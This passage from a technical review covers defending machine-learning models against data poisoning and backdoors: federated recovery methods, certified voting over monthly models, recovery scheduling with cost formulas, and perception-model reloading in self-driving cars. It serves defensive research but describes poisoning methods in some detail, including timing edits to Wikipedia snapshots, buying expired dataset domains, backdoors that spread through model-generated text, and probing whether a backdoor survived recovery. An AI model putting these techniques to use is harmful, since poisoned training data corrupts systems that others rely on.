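| Crab | About 42% of client updates, and 60% of models | At most 24, instead of 40 | 88.1% and 93.3% | Bounded distance from a model retrained from the same rollback point |
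| PDLRecover | Every model, and secret shares of the updates | About 80, instead of 1,000 | About 91% and 93% | Same form as FedRecover, with an unproven assumption about curvature |
| FAUN | The last ten rounds of updates | 50, instead of 200 | 97.3% and 97.8% | None |

### If the server misses some attackers

All four methods start from a list of malicious clients. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with lists that missed up to half of the attackers, and with lists that wrongly included up to half of the honest clients. FedRecover's error stayed almost the same as retraining's, except when the server used FedAvg and the list missed at least 40% of the attackers.

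The missed attackers also took part in the retraining, however, so the recovered model could match the retrained one without being clean. Some of the protection probably came from the rules for combining updates. One rule, the trimmed mean, discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter, while at most ten attackers remained among the 100 clients. With this rule, a backdoor's success rate stayed low even when the missed attackers enlarged their updates to make up for those the server had removed.

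Some of the poison can return in every round if attackers go undetected. Cao and colleagues argue that these attackers have little influence because the server rarely requests exact updates, but the server estimates their other updates from their stored ones, which are poisoned.

A detector can also miss far more than half of the malicious clients. Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates don't fit predictions based on their earlier ones. Against one backdoor attack, it missed 5% of the malicious clients on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. Against another attack, ALIE, in which attackers optimise their updates, it missed every malicious client on all five datasets. On three of those datasets, it also flagged every honest client, so a server that excluded the flagged clients would have recovered the model using only the malicious ones.

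*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes an attack designed to stay close to FLDetector's predictions. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the detector flagged no clients, which would leave FedRecover with none to remove. The paper also found that recovery worked less well when attackers had escaped detection, since they could take part in the recovery.

Jia and colleagues' method starts once somebody finds an input that triggers the attack. The server scores each client by how much its stored updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen class can also score highly, so the server calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. These honest clients tend to score highly on both inputs, while malicious ones score highly mainly on the first.

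This method found every malicious client in 13 of 15 combinations of attack and dataset, and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones. In one of the two exceptions, it missed 10% of the attackers. Retraining without the detected clients lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, though the missed attackers may still have had some effect. When malicious clients attacked in only a fifth of rounds, chosen at random, the method missed 35% of them, but the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time. The method needs updates from only some of the rounds, and storing them took 15 GB for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients.

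Like the other forensic methods, this one needs a wrong answer from the model to trace. Running FedRecover on a schedule doesn't avoid the problem, because given an empty list of malicious clients, it would repeat the training with the attackers included and produce roughly the same poisoned model. The server therefore has to keep enough old updates to search for malicious clients again before each scheduled recovery.

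## Voting among models trained on different periods

Temporal aggregation, Wang and Feizi's voting method, doesn't need a list of poisoned examples or malicious clients, unlike most of the recovery methods described so far. Regular updates remove older models from the vote, including any that were poisoned. A proof shows which answers an attack of limited length can't have changed.

### One new model per period

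Let Dⱼ be the data collected in period j. At the end of that period, the operator trains a model fⱼ on the last n periods of data, from Dⱼ₋ₙ₊₁ to Dⱼ. To classify an input after period i, the operator runs the k newest models, fᵢ₋ₖ₊₁ to fᵢ, and takes the answer with the most votes. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list. With n = 3 and k = 24, each of the news site's models would train on three months of headlines, and the models from the last two years would vote.

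Each model has to start from the same fixed initial parameters, not from the previous month's model, which could pass on its poison. Training also has to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that a model trained on clean months comes out the same whether or not an attacker poisoned other months.

Voting over separate parts of the data comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The method uses a hash function, which turns each example into a number, to assign every example to one of k groups, and trains one model on each group. Adding or removing an example affects only one group, and so at most one vote. The answer stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is less than half of the winner's lead. On CIFAR-10, at least half of the test images were safe against nine such changes. An attacker who submits 50 headlines a month would exceed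 that limit within a week. If the data is grouped by date instead, the guarantee no longer limits how many examples the attacker can add or remove, but it does limit the attack's timing.

### Counting the models an attack can reach

Wang and Feizi define the timing of an attack by

earliness = latest period − first poisoned period + 1

duration = last poisoned period − first poisoned period + 1

An attack that began in the latest period has an earliness of one. A period counts as poisoned if the attacker inserted or removed any data in it. The proofs assume that the attacker can't choose the dates on the data, so no poisoned example is dated before the attack began or after it ended.

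The first theorem covers attacks with an earliness of at most t. Such an attack can't have touched any data from before period i − t + 1, so every model trained before then is clean. That leaves the t newest models. In the worst case, the attacker controls all of them and gives their votes to the strongest rival. The answer y is therefore safe if, for every rival y′,

(clean models voting y) ≥ (clean models voting y′) + t

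with one extra vote needed if y′ comes before y in the list. (If t is larger than k, the attacker gets only k votes.) The number of periods per model, n, makes no difference here, because a model trained before the attack is clean however far back its data goes.

The second theorem covers attacks with a duration of at most t. Suppose the poisoned periods run from s to s + t − 1. The first affected model is fₛ, and the last is fₛ₊ₜ₊ₙ₋₂, whose training data starts at period s + t − 1. The attack therefore affects t + n − 1 consecutive models. The condition is the same as before, with t + n − 1 votes for the attacker in place of t. It has to hold for every possible s because the operator doesn't know when the attack happened.

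An operator can check both conditions by counting votes, without a clean copy of the data. If an attack of limited length could turn the clean data into today's data, removing the examples it inserted and restoring those it removed would turn today's data back into the clean data. Therefore, if the vote is safe today, no attack within the limit has changed the answer.

### A vote of 20 to 4

Suppose the news site uses n = 1 and k = 24. For a headline about a product recall, the four oldest models vote for comedy and the other 20 vote for business.

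| Earliness | Clean votes for business | Most possible votes for comedy | Is business safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 13 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Yes |
| 8 months | 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Only if business comes first in the list |
| 9 months | 11 | 4 + 9 = 13 | No |

The guarantee fails at nine months, but an attack would still succeed only if the attacker controlled nearly all of the nine newest models.

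The age of the dissenting models matters as well as their number. If the four votes for comedy came from the newest models instead, an attack in recent months would gain little by controlling those models, because they already vote for comedy. The answer would then be safe up to an earliness of 11 months, or 12 if ties went to business. The duration limit would still be seven months, or eight if ties went to business, because the attacker could have acted earlier and controlled models that vote for business.

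With n = 3 and the original votes, an attack lasting t months affects t + 2 models. The answer is then safe against attacks of up to five months, or six if a tie is broken in its favour.

The same vote in Levine and Feizi's scheme would be safe against seven or eight poisoned headlines. Temporal aggregation with n = 1 gives the same guarantee, since each headline can affect only one model, and it also protects against any number of poisoned headlines confined to seven months.

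### How poison leaves the vote

If an attack ends in period e, the last model to train on poisoned data is number e + n − 1. That model leaves the vote once there are k newer ones, at the end of period e + n + k − 1. All the poison is therefore out of the vote n + k − 1 periods after the attack ends, even if nobody noticed it. For the news site with n = 1 and k = 24, this takes 24 months. With n = 12, it would take 35 months.

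After a six-month attack with n = 1 and k = 24, six of the voting models are poisoned, and all six stay in the vote for another 18 months. After that, one leaves each month. During those 18 months, the operator relies on the clean models to outvote the poisoned ones. An operator who discovers the attack can drop the affected models immediately or retrain only those models on cleaned data, as in sharded retraining.

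If the attack continues, the vote will always include poisoned models. After 13 consecutive months of poisoning, the attacker could control 13 of the 24 models and therefore every answer. But some attacks that never end are still manageable. Suppose a frequent attacker, in the terms of Hu and Duan, poisons one month in every ten. The duration theorem doesn't help because the attack's duration keeps growing, but with n = 1, at most three of any 24 consecutive models train on a poisoned month, so any answer with a lead of at least seven votes is safe.

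According to Bose and colleagues, the attacker in this setting poisons stored datasets in one shot and doesn't react to what the model learns. This assumption seems to limit the guarantees less than it might appear to, because the proofs depend on how many models the attacker can reach and hold for any poison inside them. An attacker who watches the deployed system can choose better poison but can't reach more models.

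The exception is a system whose own answers become training data. If the news site published each headline under the category that won the vote, a successful attack in March could put wrong labels in April's data, and the attack would effectively continue after the attacker had left. For language models trained on text from other models, the risk appears to depend on the attack. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that text generated by a poisoned model rarely contains the poison, even when the attacker had poisoned 40% of that model's training data. The paper then presents an attack designed to spread through generated text. It wraps the poison in text that hides it and inserts it at phrases chosen to be easy to hijack.

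### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on the 191,939 HuffPost headlines described in the first section, using the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 of the 71 months as the test set. Each model was a linear classifier on 768 features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that stayed fixed. The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, got 54.09% of the test headlines right.

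A prediction counted as robust only if it was correct and safe under the theorems. With n = 1 and k = 24, Wang and Feizi report that a sizable share of predictions, relative to the baseline, were robust against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Clean accuracy fell very little. These limits are close to the best possible with 24 models, because even a unanimous vote is safe only against attacks that began up to 11 months earlier, or 12 if a tie breaks in its favour.

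Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees from the votes, assuming that the headlines were clean, and did not run any attacks. This is enough to establish the guarantees, but it does not show how the vote would perform against a real attack that exceeded them.

Some evidence comes from models trained on data divided by hash rather than by period. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested a backdoor attack on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 70.27% of the time on a single model and 22.51% of the time on a vote of 16 models. With 384 poisoned images, the rates were 98.27% and 97.25%. Hashing had spread the 384 images across the 16 models, about 24 to each, leaving few clean models to outvote the others. A long attack would have much the same effect on models trained on monthly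 data.

### Choosing the two numbers

Wang and Feizi tried five values of n and four of k. The table shows the accuracy of a single classifier trained on the latest n months.

| Category | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 6 | n = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 54.09% | 53.77% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 46.59% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 57.52% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 56.65% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
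| College | 42.30% | 49.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

The average hardly changes because large changes in individual categories offset each other. World news and politics change quickly, so older headlines make the classifier worse at them. Travel and college change less, so the classifier benefits from more examples. A larger n might be reasonable for a site where travel stories matter most.

It would pay for that in protection. Since an attack lasting t periods reaches t + n − 1 models, and the attacker must not control more than half of the vote, even a unanimous answer is safe only if

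t + n − 1 ≤ k/2

Any protection against a one-month attack requires k to be at least 2n. Six of the 20 combinations that Wang and Feizi tried have a smaller k, including n = 6 with k = 6, so they can't guarantee any answer against an attack of limited duration. They can still give guarantees against attacks of limited earliness.

A larger k improves both kinds of protection, and in the tests it reduced accuracy only mildly. But the older models in a large vote also slow the system's response to real events. The theorems apply equally to poisoned data and ordinary news, so if an answer is safe against anything an attacker did in the last seven months, real events in those months can't have changed it either. If the site introduces a new category, at most three of the 24 models will have been trained on it after three months, so it will almost never win the vote. This could easily happen, since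 most of HuffPost's categories were active in only some of the months.

Giving newer models more weight would help the system keep up with changes in the data, but it would also help the attacker, because a recent attack affects exactly those models.

### What the vote costs

An operator who already trains a new model every period needs little or no extra training, because the older models already exist. Wang and Feizi also avoid most of the computation of running 24 separate models for every answer, because their classifiers share one copy of RoBERTa, which processes each headline once. Each classifier then needs only 768 weights for each of the 41 categories, and all 24 together have about 757,000 weights, compared with more than 100 million in RoBERTa.

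Voting takes much more storage and computation if every voter is a full network. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that voting defences can require thousands of stored models, all of them used for each prediction, and thousands of times as much data as one classifier needs. Temporal aggregation may need only 24 models, but each period still has to supply enough data to train a decent one.

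In their ImageNet experiments, Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 networks therefore took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with one network to 35.92% with three and 18.29% with 16. A single network trained on a sixteenth of the data scored 10.93%, so the vote was only moderately more accurate than its members.

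An operator can therefore roughly estimate the final accuracy by training one model on one period's data before setting up the full system. For the news site, one month of headlines is clearly enough. A system that collects very little data each month would need longer periods, and models trained on poisoned data would then stay in the vote longer.

### Dates that can't be trusted

The news site can record when each headline arrives, and an attacker can't change that record without breaking into the site. Backdating a submission then achieves nothing, because the older models have already finished training. An attacker could still block a clean headline and submit it again later, but Wang and Feizi's definition of poisoning allows for removing and inserting data in this way.

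The assumption is much weaker for data from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list came out. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets in 2023. An operator who used the dates on such a list to build a set of monthly models could unknowingly train every one of them on new poison. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image with the list, so that users can discard any image that has changed.

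Some poisoning attacks need to last only minutes. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit remains in the snapshot. Temporal aggregation is well suited to a single attack of this kind, because it affects only one period. But an attacker can keep the attack going with a few minutes' work a month by repeating it before every snapshot.

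### What all the models have in common

As with sharded retraining, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in the shared pretrained model, which all 24 classifiers could inherit. The operator also can't keep fine-tuning the shared model on incoming headlines, because one poisoned update could change the features that every classifier uses.

Even with a clean shared network, the protection varies by headline. An attacker who can choose the headline will look for one on which the models already disagree. The votes show how long an attack would have needed to change each answer, so an operator can see which answers are vulnerable. The news site could send any headline with a limit below, say, six months to an editor. Voting also works against backdoors. If three poisoned models respond to a trigger and the other 21 do not, the trigger affects only three votes.

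### More precise guarantees, and guarantees for text

The proofs pessimistically assume that an attacker controls the vote of any poisoned model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for attackers who can only change labels. Its method calculates how many labels the attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote to each other class, then finds the fewest label changes that would alter the overall result. Suppose three models vote for the same class, and switching their votes to a particular other class would take 5, 20 and 40 label changes. The attacker must switch two of the three votes, which takes at least 25 changes, whereas the standard argument assumes that two changes could be enough.

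On CIFAR-10, this method with ten models guaranteed the median prediction against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the standard argument did with 1,000 models. The main results apply to idealised networks of infinite width, and the method divides the data among models without regard to date. A similar calculation might still be useful for monthly models. If the news site knew that an attacker could place at most five bad labels in a month, and that it would take 20 to change the vote of a particular month's model, it could count that model as safe even if the month was poisoned.

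Temporal aggregation chooses among fixed classes. Text generation is harder to protect because a language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A guarantee for the tenth token no longer holds if an attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token in turn, or on whole phrases. Because many changes of wording are harmless, they also prove a separate guarantee that an attacker can't make the system produce one particular harmful phrase.

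One test of this method used an agent that chooses which software tool to call, with 50,000 training examples split into 500 groups of 100. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of those examples to change the call to another valid one. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before this training. But a response took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. At that rate, 24 monthly models would take about seven seconds, or much less on several GPUs.

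Guarantees for longer text were weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, the vote guaranteed an average of about six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. Adding a run-off between the leading candidates raised the first figure to about eight. Attacks were less successful in practice than these limits suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.73% of the time on the vote.

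Ghitu and Wicker limit the number of poisoned examples and don't group the data by date. Their argument also applies if each model trains on a separate month, because a poisoned month can then change only one vote, as a poisoned example does in their scheme. The 20-model results then suggest that one poisoned month could leave only the first few words of an answer guaranteed.

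## Choosing how often to recover

In temporal aggregation, poisoned models leave the vote without any action by the operator. With the other methods, the operator must choose a recovery interval. If it is too long, poison stays in the model longer than necessary, and if it is too short, the operator spends resources on recoveries that achieve little.

A simple mathematical model can balance these costs. It estimates the average share of time that a machine-learning model spends compromised, which is weaker than a guarantee about any one recovered model. The estimate depends heavily on how often recovery succeeds and whether the attacker knows the schedule.

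### The share of time a model is clean

Suppose successful attacks arrive at random, at an average rate of r per day, and nobody notices them. Every T days, the operator carries out a perfect recovery, which always leaves the model clean. The chance that the model is still clean t days after a recovery is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

clean share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If an attack takes 200 days on average to succeed, r is 1/200. With a recovery every 40 days, rT is 0.2 and the model is clean 90.6% of the time. When rT is small, the compromised share is roughly rT/2, because an attack that succeeds during an interval does so halfway through it on average.

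The formula assumes that poisoning is equally likely at any moment, but the news site's classifier can be poisoned only at its monthly update. Suppose each update has a 14% chance of letting in a successful attack, and every third update includes a perfect recovery that cleans both the old data and the new. The model is then certain to be clean in the first month of each quarter, with an 86% chance of being clean in the second and 74% in the third, for an average of 87%. The best time for a recovery is at an update, because any delay would leave new poison in place for longer.

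Perfect recovery also means no compromise can last longer than T, whatever the attack rate. An operator who can't tolerate a poisoned model for more than two weeks should recover at least every two weeks, whether or not the averages justify it.

### Balancing the cost against the loss

Let c be the cost of one recovery and h the loss for each day that the model is compromised. The average cost per day is

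c/T + h · (1 − clean share), or about c/T + hrT/2 when rT is small

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T ≈ √(2c/(hr))

Suppose a recovery costs $20,000 (c), a compromised model costs $5,000 a day (h), and an attack takes 200 days on average to succeed (r = 1/200 per day). The best interval is then about √(2c/(hr)) = √(40,000/25) = 40 days. The table uses the full formula.

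| Recovery interval | Share of time compromised | Recovery cost per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 2.5% | $2,000 | $123 | $2,123 |
| 20 days | 4.8% | $1,000 | $242 | $1,242 |
| 40 days | 9.4% | $500 | $468 | $968 |
| 90 days | 19.5% | $222 | $974 | $1,196 |
| 365 days | 54.0% | $55 | $2,702 | $2,757 |

The exact best interval comes from van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, a study of a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. They prove the result for an attacker who moves at regular intervals against a defender who moves at random, but the game is symmetric, so the roles can be swapped. In the notation used here, the best T satisfies

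e^(−rT) · (1 + rT) = 1 − rc/h

For the example, the right-hand side is 0.98 and T is about 43 days. Choosing 43 days instead of 40 saves about $2 a day, so the square-root formula is good enough here.

By the same theorem, scheduled recovery isn't worth doing when c is at least h/r. In the example, c/h is four days, so if attackers recompromise the model in less than four days on average, each recovery costs more than it saves. An operator in that position needs to block the source of the poison first.

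The attack rate is the hardest number to estimate, but errors in it have a limited effect on cost because the best interval depends only on its square root. Suppose an operator estimates that the average time to compromise is 200 days and recovers every 40 days. If the true average is 50 days, the total cost is about 11% higher than with the best interval. If it is 800 days, the total cost is about 27% higher.

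The cost of a recovery should include computing and the time of the people who search the data and test the new model. Computing can cost almost nothing for a small classifier and tens of thousands of dollars for a language model. The loss from poisoning is harder to estimate for a backdoor, because it may do no harm for months and then a great deal in an hour. An average daily loss can still be a reasonable basis for a budget, but it is a poor guide to the loss on the worst day.

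Using up the error budget in certified removal can force retraining before the next scheduled recovery. FedRecover's correction period sets how often clients send exact updates during a recovery, not how often to recover.

### When a recovery leaves the poison in place

Recovery often fails, for example because the operator misses some of the poison or restores a copy that was already poisoned. Let q be the fraction of recoveries that leave a compromised model compromised, E = e^(−rT) the chance that a clean model stays clean for a whole interval, and p the chance that an interval starts with a compromised model.

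The model is clean at the end of an interval only if it was clean at the start and no attack succeeded, which has a probability of (1 − p)E. It is therefore compromised with probability 1 − (1 − p)E, and a fraction q of those cases carries over to the next interval. In the long run p stays the same from one interval to the next, so

p = q · (1 − (1 − p)E)

Solving for p gives

p = q(1 − E) / (1 − qE)

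The clean share is the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − p. With rT at 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Recoveries that fail | Intervals that start compromised | Share of time compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 23.3% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 10% of recoveries fail, the harm is small because the next recovery will probably succeed. If 50% fail, the compromised share is about two and a half times as high as with perfect recovery. If all fail, the schedule has no effect at any frequency.

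Recovering more often does little to offset a high failure rate. If half the recoveries fail in the $20,000 example, the total cost at a 40-day interval is $1,664 a day. Shortening the interval to about 28 days, the best choice at that failure rate, saves only $76 a day. Halving the failure rate to 25% while keeping the 40-day interval would save $437 a day, so the operator could spend up to about $17,000 more on each recovery to achieve this and still save money. The extra money would probably be best spent on a more thorough search for the poison.

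Even these figures may be optimistic, because they assume that each recovery has a fresh chance of working, whether or not the last one failed. A detector that misses a set of poisoned headlines in March will probably miss the same headlines in June. Suppose the detector always removes half of all attacks and never removes the other half. Attacks that it never removes succeed every 400 days on average, and once one does, all later recoveries fail. After two years, the chance that no such attack has succeeded is about 16%, and recovering every 10 days instead of every 40 would not change it.

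The operator can make failures more independent by, for example, changing the detector or the set of contributors whose data the model trains on between recoveries. Retraining only on the last two years of headlines would also help, since any missed poison would eventually drop out of the training data.

### Reloading the models in a self-driving car

The closest thing to a test of this model comes from research on self-driving cars. Engineers have long restarted software on a schedule to clear faults that build up over time, a practice they call rejuvenation. *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation* (Mendonça, Machida and Völp, 2023) applied rejuvenation to the models a car uses to recognise its surroundings. Wen and colleagues, whose traffic-sign classifier appeared in the first section, extended the work with measured accuracies and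 a driving simulator.

Both studies use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each token is a model, and the places are "healthy", "compromised" and "non-functional". Some moves happen after a random time, such as when an attack turns a healthy model into a compromised one. Others happen at fixed intervals, such as the reload every 300 seconds. Software uses the diagram to calculate how much time the system spends in each combination of states. The expected reliability is the average of the system's reliability in each combination, weighted by time.

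Wen and colleagues trained three image classifiers on German traffic signs to get realistic numbers. They inserted one random weight into the first layer of each, which lowered accuracy from 92–96% to 75–77%. In the Petri net, a healthy model becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds on average and crashes after another 1,523 seconds. A reload takes half a second. The table shows the expected reliability for systems with one, two and three models.

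| Models | Crashed models restarted, no scheduled reloads | Scheduled reload every 300 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

The basic formula reproduces the single-model figures. Without scheduled reloads, the model spends equal time healthy and compromised, so its expected reliability is the average of 0.937 (healthy) and 0.760 (compromised), or 0.848. With reloads every 300 seconds, rT is 300/1,523, or 0.197, and the model is healthy 90.8% of the time. Its expected reliability is then 0.908 × 0.937 + 0.092 × 0.760, or 0.921, compared with the published 0.920. The formula leaves out crashes and the half-second each reload takes.

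The two-model system seems to do best because it gives no answer when its models disagree, and the calculation doesn't count this as an error. Wen and colleagues note that the advantage disappears if skipping an answer is unsafe. The three-model calculation oddly gives a reliability of 0.927 when all three models are compromised, but only 0.816 when one of them is healthy. One term in the formula for three models in the same state appears to include the error rate twice, which would make those states look too reliable.

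Mendonça and colleagues compared a six-model system that reloaded one model every 600 seconds with a four-model system that had no scheduled reloads. Expected reliability was 0.935 for the first and 0.823 for the second. The systems also used different voting rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reloading from that of the voting rule or the two extra models. Reliability peaked at a reload interval of 400 to 450 seconds. The calculation didn't include financial cost, but reloading too often still lowered reliability because each reload took a model out of the vote for about three seconds.

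The results also depended on the attack rate. When a model became compromised within 525 seconds on average, the smaller system without reloads did better. It also did better when the average was above 6,000 seconds, because reloading had less to repair.

To test driving directly, Wen and colleagues gave a simulated car three versions of an object detector and had it drive each of eight routes five times with scheduled reloads and five times without. Each drive lasted about 30 seconds, so they shortened the average time to compromise to eight seconds and reloaded one model every three seconds. The car never collided in the 40 drives with reloads, but it collided in 33 of the 40 without them.

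On one route, the car made five drives at each of four reload intervals. It collided in none of the drives with reloads every three seconds, one at five seconds, two at seven and three at nine. This matches the formula's prediction, but five drives per interval are too few to measure how strong the trend is.

Voting probably contributed to the good result along with reloading, because with three models and one reload every three seconds, each model was reloaded only about every nine seconds on average. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulator study without reloads, found that three models could tolerate one compromised member. The reloading mechanism in the later study also favoured compromised models two times out of three. An operator couldn't do that without knowing which model was poisoned.

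Wen and colleagues damaged only the weights of the running models, so every reload worked and q was zero. If the reloaded copy already contains poison, the danger raised in the first section, q is one. The attack rate is also a weak point, because both studies took the 1,523 seconds from research on how often driving systems make perception errors, not on how often attackers succeed.

### Attackers who know the schedule

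Evenly spaced recoveries work well if attacks arrive at random. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, applies FlipIt to practical security problems. It states that regular moves are the best response to an opponent who moves at random, even when the defender can learn when the last attack happened.

Real attackers may not act at random. In FlipIt, either player can take control at any time by paying for a move, and neither knows who is in control until they move. If the defender moves at fixed intervals and the attacker learns when the last move was, the attacker can predict every later move and retake control immediately after each one. In the 40-day example, the compromised share would rise from 9% to nearly 100%.

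Data poisoning is slower because it takes effect only at the next update. If the news site recovers its model every quarter and updates it monthly, an attacker who submits bad headlines just after a recovery can keep the model poisoned for two months out of three. That is still much worse than the 13% of the time that the site would expect from random attacks.

One solution is to make the intervals random. Van Dijk and colleagues study exponential intervals, in which the chance of a recovery tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing the date of the last recovery doesn't help an attacker predict the next. But if attacks come at random times, random intervals leave the model compromised for more of the time than fixed ones, because some intervals are very long. With exponential intervals averaging 40 days and a 200-day average time to compromise, the model is compromised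 16.7% of the time (40/240), compared with 9.4% on a fixed 40-day schedule.

A compromise is to wait a fixed time plus a random delay. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this raised the defender's benefit (the share of time in control minus the cost of moves) by 15% to 140% over purely exponential intervals. When a move cost the attacker twice as much as the defender, the benefit rose from 0.50 to 0.72. In the 40-day example, a fixed wait of 30 days plus a random delay averaging 10 days would keep the compromised share under random attacks at 9.9%. However, an attacker who knew about the fixed wait could strike just after a recovery and count on at least 30 days of control.

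Randomness also helps less if the attacker can see when a recovery has happened. Van Dijk and colleagues note that somebody with a stolen password can find out whether it has changed by trying to log in. An attacker with a backdoor can run a similar test by submitting an input with the trigger and seeing whether it still works. In the basic game, players can find out who is in control only by making a move, which lowers their score, but this test may take almost no effort. An attacker who tested the backdoor every day could start poisoning the data again the day after it stopped working, however random the schedule was.

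Several later versions of the game come closer to this situation. According to *FlipThem*, Pham and Cid let players test whether they are in control before they move, and Laszka and colleagues studied a game in which the attacker can see the defender's moves but needs time to complete an attack.

Recovering often enough can also make attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attack costs as much as 60 days of control is worth to the attacker. If the operator recovers more often than every 60 days, say every 40, even an attacker who strikes immediately after each recovery loses money. An attacker who can't see the recoveries controls the model for at most half of each interval on average, so any interval under 120 days is short enough to deter them.

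This works only if attacks take a lot of effort or money, and poisoning can take very little of either. An attacker on the news site only has to submit some headlines. The operator could make poisoning harder by verifying contributors' identities or limiting how much each of them can submit. Bowers and colleagues give similar advice for protecting secret keys, which a company can split across several servers so that an attacker has to break into all of them. But deterrence may fail against people like those behind Poison Fountain, who aren't looking for a profit.

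Bowers and colleagues also recommend making the defender's moves take fewer resources and hiding when they happen. They use FlipIt to argue against the common rule that passwords expire every 90 days, since an attacker who knows the date can plan around it. But in some of the cases that van Dijk and colleagues studied, the defender did better if the attacker knew that the intervals between moves were exponentially distributed, because the attacker then chose a different rate of attack. A model's operator could therefore announce that recoveries are random and keep the dates secret.

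### Attacks timed to data collection

Knowing when the operator collects data may help an attacker more than knowing when recoveries take place. Carlini and colleagues worked out how precisely an attacker could time the Wikipedia snapshot attack described in the previous section.

At the time of the study, English Wikipedia produced snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in parallel, each working through its own part of the list in order, and the whole process took nearly a day. An attacker therefore had to predict when a program would reach a particular article. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start time of each snapshot, and the programs work at a similar speed every time. The prediction is

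time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)

Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copies each article into a snapshot, but an attacker can estimate the time from the public list of edits. If the snapshot includes an edit made at 10:00 but not one made at 14:00, Wikipedia copied the article between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow the range further because Wikipedia copies articles in order.

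These predictions were usually within 30 minutes of the estimated copying time, and the estimate could be off by another 27 minutes on average. An attacker could therefore expect to place an edit within about an hour of the true copying time. In 18 months of edits, Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

An attacker has to edit before the snapshot, but late enough that editors have little time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues estimate from public records, without making any malicious edits, that an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of articles. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably reduce the figure, while repeated attempts on the same article could raise it. Even a much smaller share would be enough for many of the attacks described earlier.

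A random recovery schedule does not prevent this, because the poison enters through the snapshot. An operator who collects web pages directly could visit them in random order and at unannounced times. For data with an edit history, accepting only text that has survived for several days may be simpler, and it gives editors time to remove vandalism.

The news site trains its classifier on the first of each month, so an attacker who submits headlines on the last day leaves the editors almost no time to check them. Holding each headline for two weeks before training on it would remove that advantage but would make the classifier slightly less up to date.

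### Schedules designed for drift

Operators already retrain models to keep up with changing data, and a growing body of research covers when to do it. This research is mostly about drift, however, and a schedule that handles drift well can be a poor defence against poisoning.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports the most detailed recent comparison, based on 3,933 simulations, none of which included an attacker. The model was a simple linear classifier that could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. Dasari compared a fixed schedule with two reactive rules. One retrained the model when its recent error rate rose above a threshold, and the other when ADWIN, a statistical test for change, detected a shift in the error rate. The table shows accuracy after the data began to change, on artificial data with a model that learned nothing between retrainings.

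| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best against both sudden and gradual change. The threshold rule often reacted to random noise and did 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the data had changed. ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change. The reactive rules did better when the data kept switching back and forth, but that difference was not statistically significant.

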